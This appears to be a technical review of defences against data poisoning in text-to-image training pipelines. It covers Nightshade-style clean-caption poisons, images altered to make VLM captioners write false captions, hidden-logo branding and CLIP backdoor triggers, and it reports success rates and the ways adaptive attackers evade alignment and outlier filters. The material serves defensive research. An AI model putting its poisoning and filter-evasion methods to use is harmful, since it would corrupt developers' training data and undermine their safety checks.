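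*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published model, Latent-CLIP. It compares the text with the latent that SDXL's encoder produces, whereas ordinary CLIP compares the text with the image's pixels. For a poisoned photograph of Biscuit, Latent-CLIP would receive the same cat-like latent that would mislead the diffusion network, so its score for "Our dog Biscuit on the beach" ought to fall, while ordinary CLIP still gives the pair a fairly high score. A large gap between the two scores might be a better warning than a low score from either model, because many clean pairs have poor captions and would score low on both.

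Latent-CLIP recognizes images well enough to make the idea worth trying. Becker and colleagues trained two versions on 2.7 billion image-text pairs from LAION and COYO, then tested how often each picked the right label for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The larger version was right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 to 73.5 percent for ordinary CLIP models of similar size. So a latent holds enough information to identify what a picture shows. They built the model to save computing time when steering image generation, and their experiments cover recognition, image quality and harmful content, but not poisons.

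To build such a model, a developer needs a copy of the image encoder that its generator will use. The developer does not need to know the targeted concept, the destination concept or the poisoner's encoder. A perturbation made for another encoder harms the generator only if it also shifts the latent that the developer's encoder produces, and the alignment model receives that same latent.

The dependence on one encoder is also the main practical drawback. SDXL's encoder keeps four numbers at each position and Qwen-Image's keeps 16, so Latent-CLIP cannot process Qwen-Image's latents. A developer who changes encoders has to train a new alignment model. Training took a little over four days for each version of Latent-CLIP, on 128 processors for the smaller and 256 for the larger. The publisher of an open dataset would need a separate model for each encoder, because the dataset's users train many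 different generators.

An alignment model that scores latents might not catch these poisons, for three reasons. First, the limit on visible change may keep the poisoned image's latent far from a cat image's latent. The diffusion network evidently learns the wrong association even from this partial shift, but an alignment model might depend on other features of the latent and still match it with "dog".

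The alignment model's own training data could also contain poisons. If the model trains on latents, a clean-caption poison is in effect a dirty-label one, because it pairs, for example, a cat-like latent with a caption about a dog. Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, cite earlier work in which three bad examples among 3 million were enough to attack a CLIP-type model. They propose a training method that makes such models more resistant, but designed it for models that take pixels as input.

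An adaptive attacker could also include the alignment model when computing the perturbation. Wu and colleagues did this with ordinary CLIP for images that trick a VLM into writing a false caption, and the share of these images that the filter caught fell from 100 to 6 percent. Attacking a model like Latent-CLIP would be harder, because the same latent would have to register as a cat in the diffusion network and as a dog in the filter. This may well be possible, since the two networks differ.

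### When the generator and the filter share an encoder

The mismatch between encoders may disappear in newer generators. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual compressing encoder with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model that they left unchanged. Their diffusion network learns to generate SigLIP 2's features, and a separate decoder turns those features into pixels. In pretraining, this design outperformed the encoder from the first FLUX model at every model size they tried, from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters. In one comparison, it learned to draw the requested objects four times as fast.

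SigLIP 2 is also one of the two models that filter web captions in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*. A developer could therefore use the same network to filter images and encode them for training. A perturbation that gave Biscuit the features of a cat would then also change the features used to compute the alignment score, so the filter should catch many more poisons than it did in Nightshade's test.

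The poisoner would still have some room to evade the alignment score, because it depends on a single summary vector for the whole image. The generator in Tong and colleagues' design trains on 256 positions with 1,152 numbers each, or nearly 295,000 in total. A careful poisoner might hold the summary vector steady while changing the rest. Tong and colleagues' experiments measure image quality and training speed, so how much room this leaves is unknown.

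Other developers have partly moved towards latent spaces organised by meaning. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX.2, says such a space is easier for a generator to learn but may reproduce fine visual detail less faithfully. According to *FLUX.2*, chrisg777's personal notes on the company's analysis, its developers trained the new encoder partly to agree with recognition networks such as DINOv2. Mage-Flow and MOSS-Image also build on FLUX.2's latents. If these latents have more in common with CLIP's features, a perturbation that moves a dog towards a cat in the latent space should also move it further towards a cat in CLIP's space, and alignment filtering should catch more poisons. Someone could test this fairly easily by computing poisons for FLUX.2's public encoder and scoring them with CLIP.

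## Does recaptioning with a vision-language model remove or reveal the poison?

Recaptioning corrects dirty-label poisons but not clean-caption poisons. A VLM will normally recaption a picture of a cat labelled "a dog" as "cat". It will still caption a poisoned photograph of a dog as "dog", which is accurate but leaves the false association in place.

A developer can train on the new caption instead of the scraped one, which overwrites any false text. The developer can also compare the two captions to test the original image-caption pair, since a conflict suggests that something is wrong with it.

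### Three images in the same pipeline

Wu and colleagues trace three kinds of poison through a pipeline with a VLM captioner. The table adapts their account to an attacker who wants the word "dog" to produce cats, and adds the comparison test.

| Image | Web caption | New caption | Effect of training on the new caption | Result of comparing captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat (dirty-label poison) | "A dog on the beach" | "A cat on wet sand" | Harmless | Conflict |
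| Photograph of a dog with a cat-like latent (clean-caption poison) | "Our dog Biscuit on the beach" | "A brown dog on wet sand" | Poison intact | Agreement |
| Photograph of a cat, altered to deceive the captioner | "Our cat on the beach" | "A dog on wet sand" | New false pair | Conflict |

The altered cat in the last row is a mislabelling poison. Its perturbation acts on the captioner, not on the generator's image encoder, so the developer's own pipeline creates a dirty-label pair that never existed on the web. Comparing the web caption with the new one exposes the poison only if the web caption is truthful. An attacker who posts the altered cat as "a dog" makes the two captions agree, though an alignment filter on web captions may then remove the pair as an ordinary mismatch.

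Overwriting is also less complete in practice than in the table, because many developers keep the old captions too. If a dirty-label poison survived filtering, a model trained at the MOSS-Image team's rate would still see the false caption in one exposure out of five. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline that preserves web captions with a CLIP alignment score above 0.65, rewrites those between 0.30 and 0.65, and replaces those that score lower. (These cut-offs are too high for raw cosine similarities, so they must refer to a rescaled score.) When it rewrites a caption, the captioner receives the old text as well as the image. A picture of a cat on a beach, captioned "a dog on the beach", could plausibly land in the middle band because the caption is partly right, and the captioner would then start from text that contains the false word.

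The comparison test would also produce many false alarms, because web captions are often poor and the new captions contain errors too. *VIVECaption* (2026) reports that VLM captioners commonly invent details and handle fine detail poorly. A usable test would have to look for contradictions and ignore mere differences. "Biscuit's first summer" neither contradicts nor confirms "a brown dog on wet sand", so a developer would learn nothing from comparing them.

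*MirrorCheck* (2024) checks an image without using its old caption. It gives the new caption to an image generator, then uses a pretrained image encoder to measure how similar the generated picture is to the original. If the similarity is low, it marks the original as suspect. For the altered cat, the generator would draw a dog, so the similarity should be low unless the perturbation also misleads the encoder. The generator would also draw a dog for the poisoned photograph of Biscuit, but that picture would match the original, so the method would not flag it.

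### Would a better captioner catch Nightshade?

To test recaptioning, Nightshade's developers discarded the captions in a poisoned dataset, generated new ones with BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, and trained on the result. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points. BLIP's captions often still named the poisoned concept or something related to it. The developers expected this because most captioners build on CLIP-like models and miss the same things those models miss.

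There is little reason to think that a stronger captioner than BLIP, which is weak by current standards, would help. To break the false association, the captioner would have to write "cat" for the poisoned dog image. The generator would then train on a cat-like latent paired with the word "cat", which does no harm to "dog". But a captioner would write "cat" only if the perturbation misled it in the same way as the generator. Better captioners describe more accurately what people see, which here is a dog, so they should preserve the poison more reliably. Comparing two captions would work only if one came from a model that takes the generator's latents as input, as Latent-CLIP does for alignment.

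Longer captions might weaken the poison somewhat. Nightshade works best when captions concentrate on one concept, and current captioners describe much more. The captions in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) average about 200 tokens (words or word fragments). A caption that also describes the sand, the waves and the evening light would spread the poison's influence over more words. But longer captions would also spread the influence of clean dog photographs, so the balance between poisoned and clean images might hardly change. Some pipelines also give each image a very short caption, which would focus the poison on one concept again.

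### Images that deceive the captioner

The success of a mislabelling poison depends on how often the captioner gives an altered image the intended false caption. Wu and colleagues measured this with three open captioners and two image collections. They chose 25 pairs of concepts from the 100 most common in each collection. They counted an image as mislabelled only if its new caption named the false concept, did not name the true one, and matched a picture of the false concept better according to CLIP.

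| Captioner | LAION-Aesthetics | Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The researchers suggest that the second collection gave higher rates because its detailed photographs leave more room to hide a perturbation than the plain backgrounds common in LAION. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. Rewording the captioner's instruction made almost no difference, even when the new wording asked for accuracy and no speculation. The pipeline in *Steering Visual Generation* uses a similar instruction, telling its captioner to be absolutely accurate and to imagine nothing. This may reduce ordinary errors but probably gives little protection against these images.

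In this experiment the attacker had a full copy of the captioner. To see how realistic that is, Wu and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2024. For three of them, including SDXL and FLUX, the developers disclosed nothing useful about the training data or captions. For nine of the other ten, the developers stated that they used images from the internet. In its 2023 report on DALL-E 3, OpenAI was the first to say that VLM captions greatly improved a model, and every documented generator since then has used them. All of those developers except OpenAI and Google used a captioner that anyone can download.

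A private captioner gives some protection, since images made for one open captioner deceived others less than 1 percent of the time. But images designed for unfamiliar captioners deceived LLaVA 73 percent of the time, BLIP-3 81 percent, and CogVLM only 19 percent. They also deceived Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42 percent of the time and Google's 45 percent. An attacker can also query such a service and post only the images that work. When told of the results, Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

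Both captioners and attacks have improved a great deal since then. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images so that a model shown any of them would describe a different picture. They then asked recent models to describe the images in at most 25 words.

| Model | Altered images that drew the intended false description |
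|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82% |
| InternVL3-78B | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% |

Developers use some of these models to write training captions. The pipeline in *Steering Visual Generation* uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the developers of the X-Omni generator recaptioned 200 million web images with the 72B version.

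These rates are hard to apply to a scraper. The test images were 224 by 224 pixels, and most pipelines would discard anything that small. Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the similarity between a description of the altered image and a description of the picture it was meant to imitate, with 0.5 out of 1 as the threshold for success. A description could reach that score and still mention the true object, which Wu and colleagues' criteria rule out. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies a threshold of 0.9 to a related attack and reports success rates of about 3 to 15 percent on GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The looser threshold is probably more relevant to poisoning, though, because the false caption needs little more than the wrong noun.

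These images target captioners, so the results cannot be used to predict how the same models would caption a Nightshade image. They show that even a stronger captioner can caption an image unreliably when someone has altered it to mislead captioners.

### What the false captions do to a generator

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained generators on 12,500 pairs each, including 125 mislabelling poisons for each of 25 concepts. They then prompted each model for the poisoned concepts and used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed them. For comparison, they repeated the test with unaltered images and false captions.

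| Generator | Wrong images after mislabelling poisons | Wrong images after dirty-label poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 model fails the same check about 9 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that mislabelling poisons sometimes outperform dirty-label ones because the perturbation raises the training loss, which leads to larger updates.

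The same images worked on all three generators, whose designs differ considerably. Unlike a Nightshade image, a mislabelling poison does not depend on the generator's image encoder, because any generator that trains on the image and its false caption learns the false association. The attacker has to tailor the images to the captioner instead, and many developers may use the same popular captioner.

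The 25 poison groups made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, and the researchers included only images that had already deceived the captioner. They also trained one model from scratch, which is closer to real training. Its training set of about 500,000 pairs included 500 poisons per concept, or 2.5 percent of the set in all, and 97 percent of the images it generated for the poisoned concepts were wrong. Even 2.5 percent is far more than an attacker could expect in a crawl of billions of pairs.

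On Stable Diffusion 2.1, even 25 poisons per concept made 58 percent of generated images wrong, and 50 made 82 percent wrong. A filter therefore has to catch nearly all the poisons to protect a small fine-tuning run.

### Filters that run after captioning

Wu and colleagues next tested four filters on the finished image-caption pairs, setting each to discard 5 percent of clean pairs. They used CogVLM's captions and the four concept pairs that had been easiest to mislabel.

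| What the filter measures | Poisons removed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| Training loss of a generator | 45% |
| Image-text alignment | 100% |

Random removal would have caught 5 percent of the poisons, so the image-quality filter was nearly useless and the caption-quality filter was worse than chance. A fluent, detailed caption can still describe the wrong animal. The loss filter would leave about 69 of 125 poisons, which should still be enough to make more than 80 percent of the images wrong, based on the dose test on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

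The alignment filter removed every poison, because CLIP gives a low score to a picture of a cat captioned "a dog". But this protects a developer only if they run the filter on the new captions. The Qwen-Image team exempts its own VLM's captions from such filtering, so these poisons could reach its training data.

The protection also disappeared when the attacker knew about the filter, which then removed only 6 percent of the images, about as many as expected by chance. Images made for unfamiliar captioners evaded the filter nearly as well without targeting it, with 13 percent removed.

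Caption length may also matter. The captioner in these tests was instructed to use no more than twenty words. Many CLIP models cut off long texts, and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) notes that this limits how well CLIP can score long captions. CLIP could still score an error at the start of a long caption, such as the wrong animal, but an error in the fourth sentence might be cut off. The same paper finds that publishers of recaptioned datasets rarely include an audit of how well the new captions match the images.

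### Cleaning the image before captioning it

A developer can instead caption a processed copy of each image and pair the caption with the original. If the processing removes the perturbation, the captioner describes the real content. JPEG compression worked perfectly against the basic attack.

| Processing before captioning | Mislabelled, basic attack | Mislabelled, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
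| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% |

The adaptive attacker had prepared the images only for JPEG compression, but they also survived blur and noise better. Jia and colleagues found even greater resistance. JPEG compression lowered their attack's average success on six commercial models from 86 to 80 percent. The most effective of the six defences they tried, a trained cleaning network called DISCO, lowered it to 59 percent. These tests used only 100 images per model.

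Wu and colleagues had better results with DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any perturbation. Only 1.7 percent of the adaptive attacker's images then received the false caption. However, DiffPure also erased real detail, and the average alignment between clean images' captions and the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the training set would have fallen below a cut-off of 0.2. A generator trained on such captions produced visibly worse pictures, including one that was meant to show two birds by the sea but contained no birds. DiffPure is also very slow.

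None of this affects a clean-caption poison, because the original image still goes into training. A developer would have to train on the cleaned image to remove that kind of poison.

### More than one captioner

If an attacker prepares an image for one captioner, another may still describe it correctly. To train its 2024 image generator SANA, Nvidia captioned each image with several VLMs and selected one caption, favouring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues copied this setup with their three captioners and tested the adaptive attack against it.

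When the pipeline always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99 percent of the altered images got the false caption, because the attacker had already made it score well in CLIP. When the choice was as random as the system allowed, the rate fell to 38 percent, close to the one in three expected if the attack worked on one of the three captioners. Even so, the poisoned model drew the wrong thing 60 percent of the time.

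A developer could learn more by comparing the captions than by choosing one at random. If two models write "cat" and one writes "dog", the disagreement is a warning sign. Captions from several models are often already available. For example, those that Aubin and colleagues added to MONET come from models including InternVL3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues did not test such a comparison.

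Jia and colleagues' results suggest a limit to comparing captions from different models. They used the same 1,000 images for every model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the intended false description for 82 percent of them and InternVL3-78B for 87 percent, so both must have done so for at least 69 percent. On those images, the two models' captions would tend to agree even though both were wrong. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the overlap is at least 57 percent. Comparing captions should therefore work well against images made to deceive one particular model and much less well against images made to deceive models in general.

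Poisons of this kind may become more common. Wu and colleagues published their code and said they were preparing a separate tool, Hemlock, for artists to use to discourage unauthorised training on their work.

### When the caption leaves something out

A caption can also be true but incomplete. In *Silent Branding Attack*, the attacker blends a logo into each picture, perhaps on a backpack or a chair, and the captions do not mention it. A model trained on enough of these images starts adding the logo to its own pictures, even when the prompt does not ask for it.

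The researchers first noticed the effect when they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained a toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model drew of "a cozy campfire scene". With logos, the attack needs a large share of the data. A logo appeared in 45 percent of SDXL's outputs when every training image contained it, and in 10.5 percent when a quarter of them did. Targeting one concept needs far less altered data. When the researchers added the logo only to pictures of backpacks, altering just 5 percent of the training set, it appeared in 48.5 percent of outputs. Because the logo is in the picture itself, the attack does not depend on a particular encoder, and it also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

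The team did not test recaptioning, but it asked GPT-4o to review images one at a time, as someone preparing a training set would, and let it reject any as manipulated. GPT-4o rejected the altered images about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals. It did better when it received several images together and could detect the repeated logo, and once it had found the logo in one image, it tended to find it in the next. It still missed some, and the team reports only examples from this multi-image test, not an overall detection rate.

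A detailed caption could plausibly do more against these poisons than against Nightshade. If the VLM writes "a backpack with a round red emblem", the text-to-image model can associate the emblem with those words and has less reason to draw it on every backpack. This follows from the toy experiment, where the effect depended on something the captions left out. But the new caption would not contradict the old one, so comparing the two would not reveal the poison. A logo is also not a sign of poisoning in itself. According to the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), Ovis-Image's developers deliberately include logos and posters in their training data so that the model learns to draw text. A developer would have to search the captions for the same emblem appearing unusually often.

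All of this requires the captioner to mention the logo, and captioners can easily omit small additions. The nearest test is in *Vis-Poison* (2026), which studied altered images that AI systems retrieve when answering questions. The edits changed details such as a colour, a sign or the number of objects. GPT-5.4 captioned 180 of the images, and other models then screened the captions and checked their facts against the web. This blocked only 23 percent of the images, but images were blocked when their captions were judged false or unsafe, so the figure doesn't measure how many captions mentioned the edit. Someone scraping images could test this more directly, and fairly cheaply, by inserting a known logo into a few thousand of them and counting how many of the new captions mention it.

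## Do poisoned images stand out as outliers in feature space?

Images that carry a backdoor trigger, such as a small patch pasted into a corner, often stand out, and simple outlier detectors can find nearly all of them. Clean-caption poisons probably don't stand out in CLIP's feature space, because CLIP mostly classifies them as ordinary pictures of dogs. They should be outliers for a detector that also uses the generator's own encoder, but the experiments closest to this test don't include detection rates for Nightshade.

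### From class centres to local density

An outlier detector uses a network such as CLIP to convert each image into a vector, then looks for vectors far from the rest. The simplest version averages the vectors of all images captioned "dog" and flags the images furthest from that average. This works if the vectors for a concept form one compact group. But web images captioned "dog" include photographs, cartoons, shop logos and hot dogs, so a harmless cartoon may lie much further from the average than a poisoned photograph.

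Local methods compare an image only with its nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) is the average density around an image's neighbours divided by the density around the image itself. An image whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' scores about 1, and an image in a much emptier spot scores higher. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use a simplified version based on the k-distance, which is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score of a point q is

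score(q) = average of k-distance(q) / k-distance(o), over the k nearest neighbours o of q

In an example with five points on a plane and k = 2, four points are the corners of a small square and the fifth lies some distance away.

| Point | Position | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B, C | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | A, D | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | A, D | 1 | 1 |
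| D | (1, 1) | B, C | 1 | 1 |
| E | (5, 3) | D, B | 5 | 5 |

E's second-nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 5. Both its neighbours have a k-distance of 1, so E scores (5/1 + 5/1)/2 = 5. The full LOF, which smooths the distances, gives 4.7. If the square's sides were 5 long, each corner would have a k-distance of 5, as large as E's, but would still score 1. The score therefore doesn't flag a concept's images merely because they are thinly spread.

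The method can miss poisons that cluster together. If three poisons lay close together near E, each would have the other two as its nearest neighbours, and all three would score about 1. To detect a tight group, k has to be larger than the group, or the detector has to compare each image with a random sample that contains few of the group's other members.

### Finding images with a backdoor trigger

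In a backdoor attack, the poisoner adds the same trigger to many training images and pairs them with captions about one target, such as bananas. A CLIP model trained on those pairs learns to match any image containing the trigger with "banana". Huang and colleagues trained such models on 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, after poisoning 0.01 to 0.1 percent of them. They used each poisoned model to compute features for its own training data, then scored every image against a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k = 16.

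The trigger is such a strong signal that the model places images containing it close together and far from all other images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, a batch contains about two poisoned images, so nearly all of a poison's 16 nearest neighbours are clean and distant. The table shows the share of clean images that the simplified LOF flagged when its threshold was loose enough to catch 95 percent of the poisons. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two common designs for CLIP's image encoder.

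| Poison | FPR with ResNet-50 | FPR with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, false captions | 0.25% | 23% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.03% | 63% |
| Regular wave pattern | 0.04% | 13% |
| Photo filter | 0.27% | 13% |
| Slight warping | 0.30% | 22% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 4.4% | 56% |
| One image repeated with many false captions | 0.06% | 5.7% |
| Small patch, true captions | 11% | 79% |

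The encoder makes a large difference. With ViT-B/16, the plain k-distance beat the more refined density ratio on most triggers. Huang and colleagues suggest screening with ResNet-50 and then training any model on the remaining images. When they removed the most suspicious 10 percent of images and retrained, the success rates of most attacks fell from 67–100 percent to below 1 percent, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

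The method also gave some of its highest scores in CC3M to images that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had planted. These included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and a set of similar birthday-cake pictures that all had the same caption. The cake appeared 798 times, in about 0.03 percent of the image-caption pairs. To test whether the cake worked as a backdoor, the researchers computed a cake-like pattern and added it to unrelated test photographs. Their model then matched 92 percent of the photographs with the cake caption, and a public model trained on a larger version of the dataset matched 99 percent.

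The same procedure with "a photo of great white shark" reached only 45 and 13 percent in two attempts. The comparison favours the cake, because the search for its pattern started from a real cake picture, while the shark search started from random values. But the gap is wide enough that an accidental backdoor is still the most likely explanation.

Random batches probably made this discovery possible. With 798 copies among 2.3 million pairs, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.7 copies on average, so a cake was often the only one in its batch. In a search of the whole collection with k = 16, each cake's nearest neighbors would have been other cakes, and its score would have been ordinary. In a current pipeline, deduplication would probably remove many of the copies before any such search.

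Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who controls the model's training and penalises high outlier scores for the poisons. Detection improved slightly. This result is little evidence about an attacker who can only post images, because that attacker doesn't control the training.

### Why clean-caption poisons are harder to isolate

In those experiments, the poison most similar to a clean-caption poison is the patch added to images whose captions already mention bananas. It was the hardest poison to find with both encoders, and also on two other datasets. (With ViT-B/16 the attack succeeded only 19 percent of the time, so the 79 percent in the table describes a weak attack.) Even these images share a visible patch, which Nightshade images lack.

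The features also came from a model that had already learned the trigger. If a developer trained CLIP on Nightshade images of dogs, CLIP would mostly encode them as dogs, matching their captions, so training would do little to move their features away from those of other dog images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* likewise found that protected images still cluster by their content.

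Batch size is another obstacle. A concept that appears in 0.04 percent of a collection averages less than one image per batch of 2,048. Most of a poisoned dog image's 16 nearest neighbours would then show other animals or outdoor scenes, and the detector could detect only that the image is unusual among images in general, not among images of dogs. To compare it with other dogs, a developer would have to group images by caption first or search the whole collection for neighbours. That search would also bring together the poisons for one concept, if they resemble one another.

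Some evidence points the other way. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that small perturbations designed to fool image classifiers shift CLIP's vectors measurably and in a fairly consistent direction. Their detector measures an image's similarity to ten phrases, such as "An image with high-frequency noise", and combines the similarities into one score, using 200 clean images and no examples of the attack to set the weights.

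An even simpler version scores an image by how close it lies to where strongly perturbed images end up. For five of seven attacks, a perturbed image scored as more suspicious than a clean one 82 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was only 66 to 67 percent for the other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. These two were also the hardest to detect with the ten phrases.

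So CLIP's features can identify a dog and still reflect a disturbance in the pixels. Krakover and colleagues tested only attacks on classifiers, so we don't know whether the features also reflect Nightshade perturbations in this way. Grainy or heavily compressed photographs, which are common on the web, would presumably score high too. Shan and colleagues ran the only outlier test on Nightshade itself, using training gradients instead of image features. It caught less than a third of the poisons at a 10 percent false positive rate.

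### Poisons in the generator's latent space

A poisoned dog photograph may lie among images of cats in the generator's latent space. If the density there is normal, a density detector would miss the poison. The combination of a cat-like latent and a caption about a dog should still look odd. A detector could look up the poison's nearest neighbours in latent space and check whether their captions mention dogs.

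Deep k-NN, an older defence for image classifiers, flags a training image when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours in feature space. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SAGE* on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, against three attacks that leave the labels correct. One moves an image's features onto those of an image from another class, much as Nightshade does. Deep k-NN caught between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisons, depending on the attack and its strength, and wrongly removed about 187 clean images each time.

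Web captions would make the comparison harder than ten simple labels do. Raw latents are also a poor guide to meaning because they preserve an image's layout and colours. A dog and a cat in the same pose on the same beach may have closer latents than two dogs in different places. The detector would work better with a network trained to recognise objects from latents.

With such a network, a developer could leave the caption out altogether and compare what two encoders make of the same image:

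1. A model that takes pixels, such as CLIP, estimates which objects the image shows. For the poisoned photograph of Biscuit, the likely answer is a dog.
2. A model that takes the generator's latents, such as Latent-CLIP, does the same. If the perturbation has worked, a cat should rank unusually high.
3. The developer flags images on which the two estimates differ strongly.

This test relies on the mismatch between encoders that Shan and colleagues describe. Its main practical problem is that Latent-CLIP and comparable CLIP models each mislabel more than a quarter of ImageNet photographs, so flagging every image whose top labels differ would discard many clean ones. The threshold would have to depend on how confident both models are and how different their labels are, so that confusing two breeds of terrier, for example, would not count.

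The closest tested method compares two models rather than two encoders. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with an image classifier that may contain a backdoor. For each training image, they calculate the probability that CLIP and the suspect classifier each assign to the label. If CLIP assigns it a very low probability, the label is probably false. If the suspect classifier assigns it an unusually high probability early in training, a trigger may be making the image too easy to classify.

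Retraining with these two signals reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97 percent to 0.2 percent. Three of the attacks used true labels, and CLIP's probabilities alone couldn't expose them, so their detection depended on the suspect classifier. That signal is unlikely to work on Nightshade, because a shared trigger makes an image easy to learn, while a cat-like latent with a dog caption should be hard, at least for a model that isn't yet poisoned. Xu and colleagues report the attacks' success after retraining, which doesn't show how many poisons each signal caught.

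Another test compares how well an image matches different wordings of the same caption. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a CLIP model that contains a backdoor, an image with the trigger matches the attacker's target caption closely but matches paraphrases of it poorly. A poisoned photograph of a dog should pass such a test in a clean CLIP model, because it matches "a dog", "a puppy" and "man's best friend" about equally well.

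### How well the autoencoder redraws the image

A developer can also examine the latent by turning it back into a picture. The generator's encoder E and decoder D were trained together to reproduce images, so a clean photograph of a dog should come back as nearly the same photograph. If a perturbation has moved the latent towards a cat, the decoder will draw something that differs from the original. The reconstruction error is

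error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

This measure comes from *IMPRESS*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), who noticed that a Monet painting protected with Glaze was visibly changed when reconstructed, with traces of the Cubist style the perturbation targeted. They used the reconstruction error to remove perturbations rather than to detect them. Their program searches for an image that looks almost the same as the protected one but has a low reconstruction error, on the assumption that such an image no longer contains the perturbation.

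Purification worked well against their own implementation of Glaze. They fine-tuned a generator on 24 paintings by one artist and used a CLIP-based classifier to test whether the new pictures matched the artist's style. The match rate was 91 percent after training on clean paintings, 43 percent after training on protected ones, and 87 percent after training on purified ones. Reducing the error therefore removed most of the perturbation's effect, which is good indirect evidence that the two are linked. The evidence from PhotoGuard, a tool that protects photographs from AI editing, is weaker because plain JPEG compression worked about as well as purification there.

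The result has a good chance of holding for Nightshade, because Glaze minimises almost the same formula. Both tools pull an image's latent towards that of a target image, while LPIPS limits the visible change. But Glaze's target is the same painting in another style, whereas Nightshade's is a picture of something else. Cao and colleagues did not test Nightshade.

They also report no detection rates. A usable detector would need a threshold, but clean images differ a great deal in how well they survive compression. Small print, distant faces and dense foliage lose detail in the latent, so a clean photograph of a hedge might have a higher error than a poisoned image of a dog on a plain beach. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing the CLIP vectors of the original and the reconstruction, though this is untested. Both vectors should stay near "dog" if the reconstruction has only lost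 some fine detail, but the reconstruction's vector should move away if the image has shifted towards a cat. This would combine the reconstruction test with the disagreement test and, unlike Latent-CLIP, would need no newly trained model.

The reconstruction test, like an alignment model for latents, can use the encoder from the developer's own generator. If the test misses a perturbation because the perturbation doesn't affect that encoder's output, the image will probably do little harm.

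An adaptive attacker would try to keep the reconstruction error low. Cao and colleagues simulated this by adding a term for the error to Glaze's formula. With a moderate weight on that term, the protection was as strong as before, but purification still restored the classifier's figure to 82 percent. With a very large weight, the protection mostly failed even without purification. Keeping the error low appears to conflict with protecting the image, which makes sense because a latent that decodes to a faithful picture of a dog has to keep most of what makes it a dog's latent. But the researchers measured only whether purification still worked, and not whether the adapted images had normal reconstruction errors. A poisoner might also find changes to the latent that barely affect the decoder's output but do affect the diffusion network.

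### Comparing images with a few known poisons

All the methods so far look for something unusual without using known examples of poisons. SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, starts from a small set of images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the standard setting, it needs only 22 images, made up of two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisons.

A network trained on a separate set of photographs converts every image into a vector. For each candidate, SAGE computes the cosine similarity s_j to every verified example j and takes a weighted average:

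score = Σ exp(τ·s_j)·g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_j)

Here g_j is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean image, and τ controls how much more the closest examples count. Suppose τ is 13, and a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts about 180 times as much as each clean image, and the score is 0.95. SAGE removes any candidate that scores 0.5 or more.

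Against the three attacks on which Deep k-NN did poorly, SAGE caught at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and wrongly removed about 270 to 510 clean images, or 0.5 to 1 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught only 126 of 250 poisons, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 percent.

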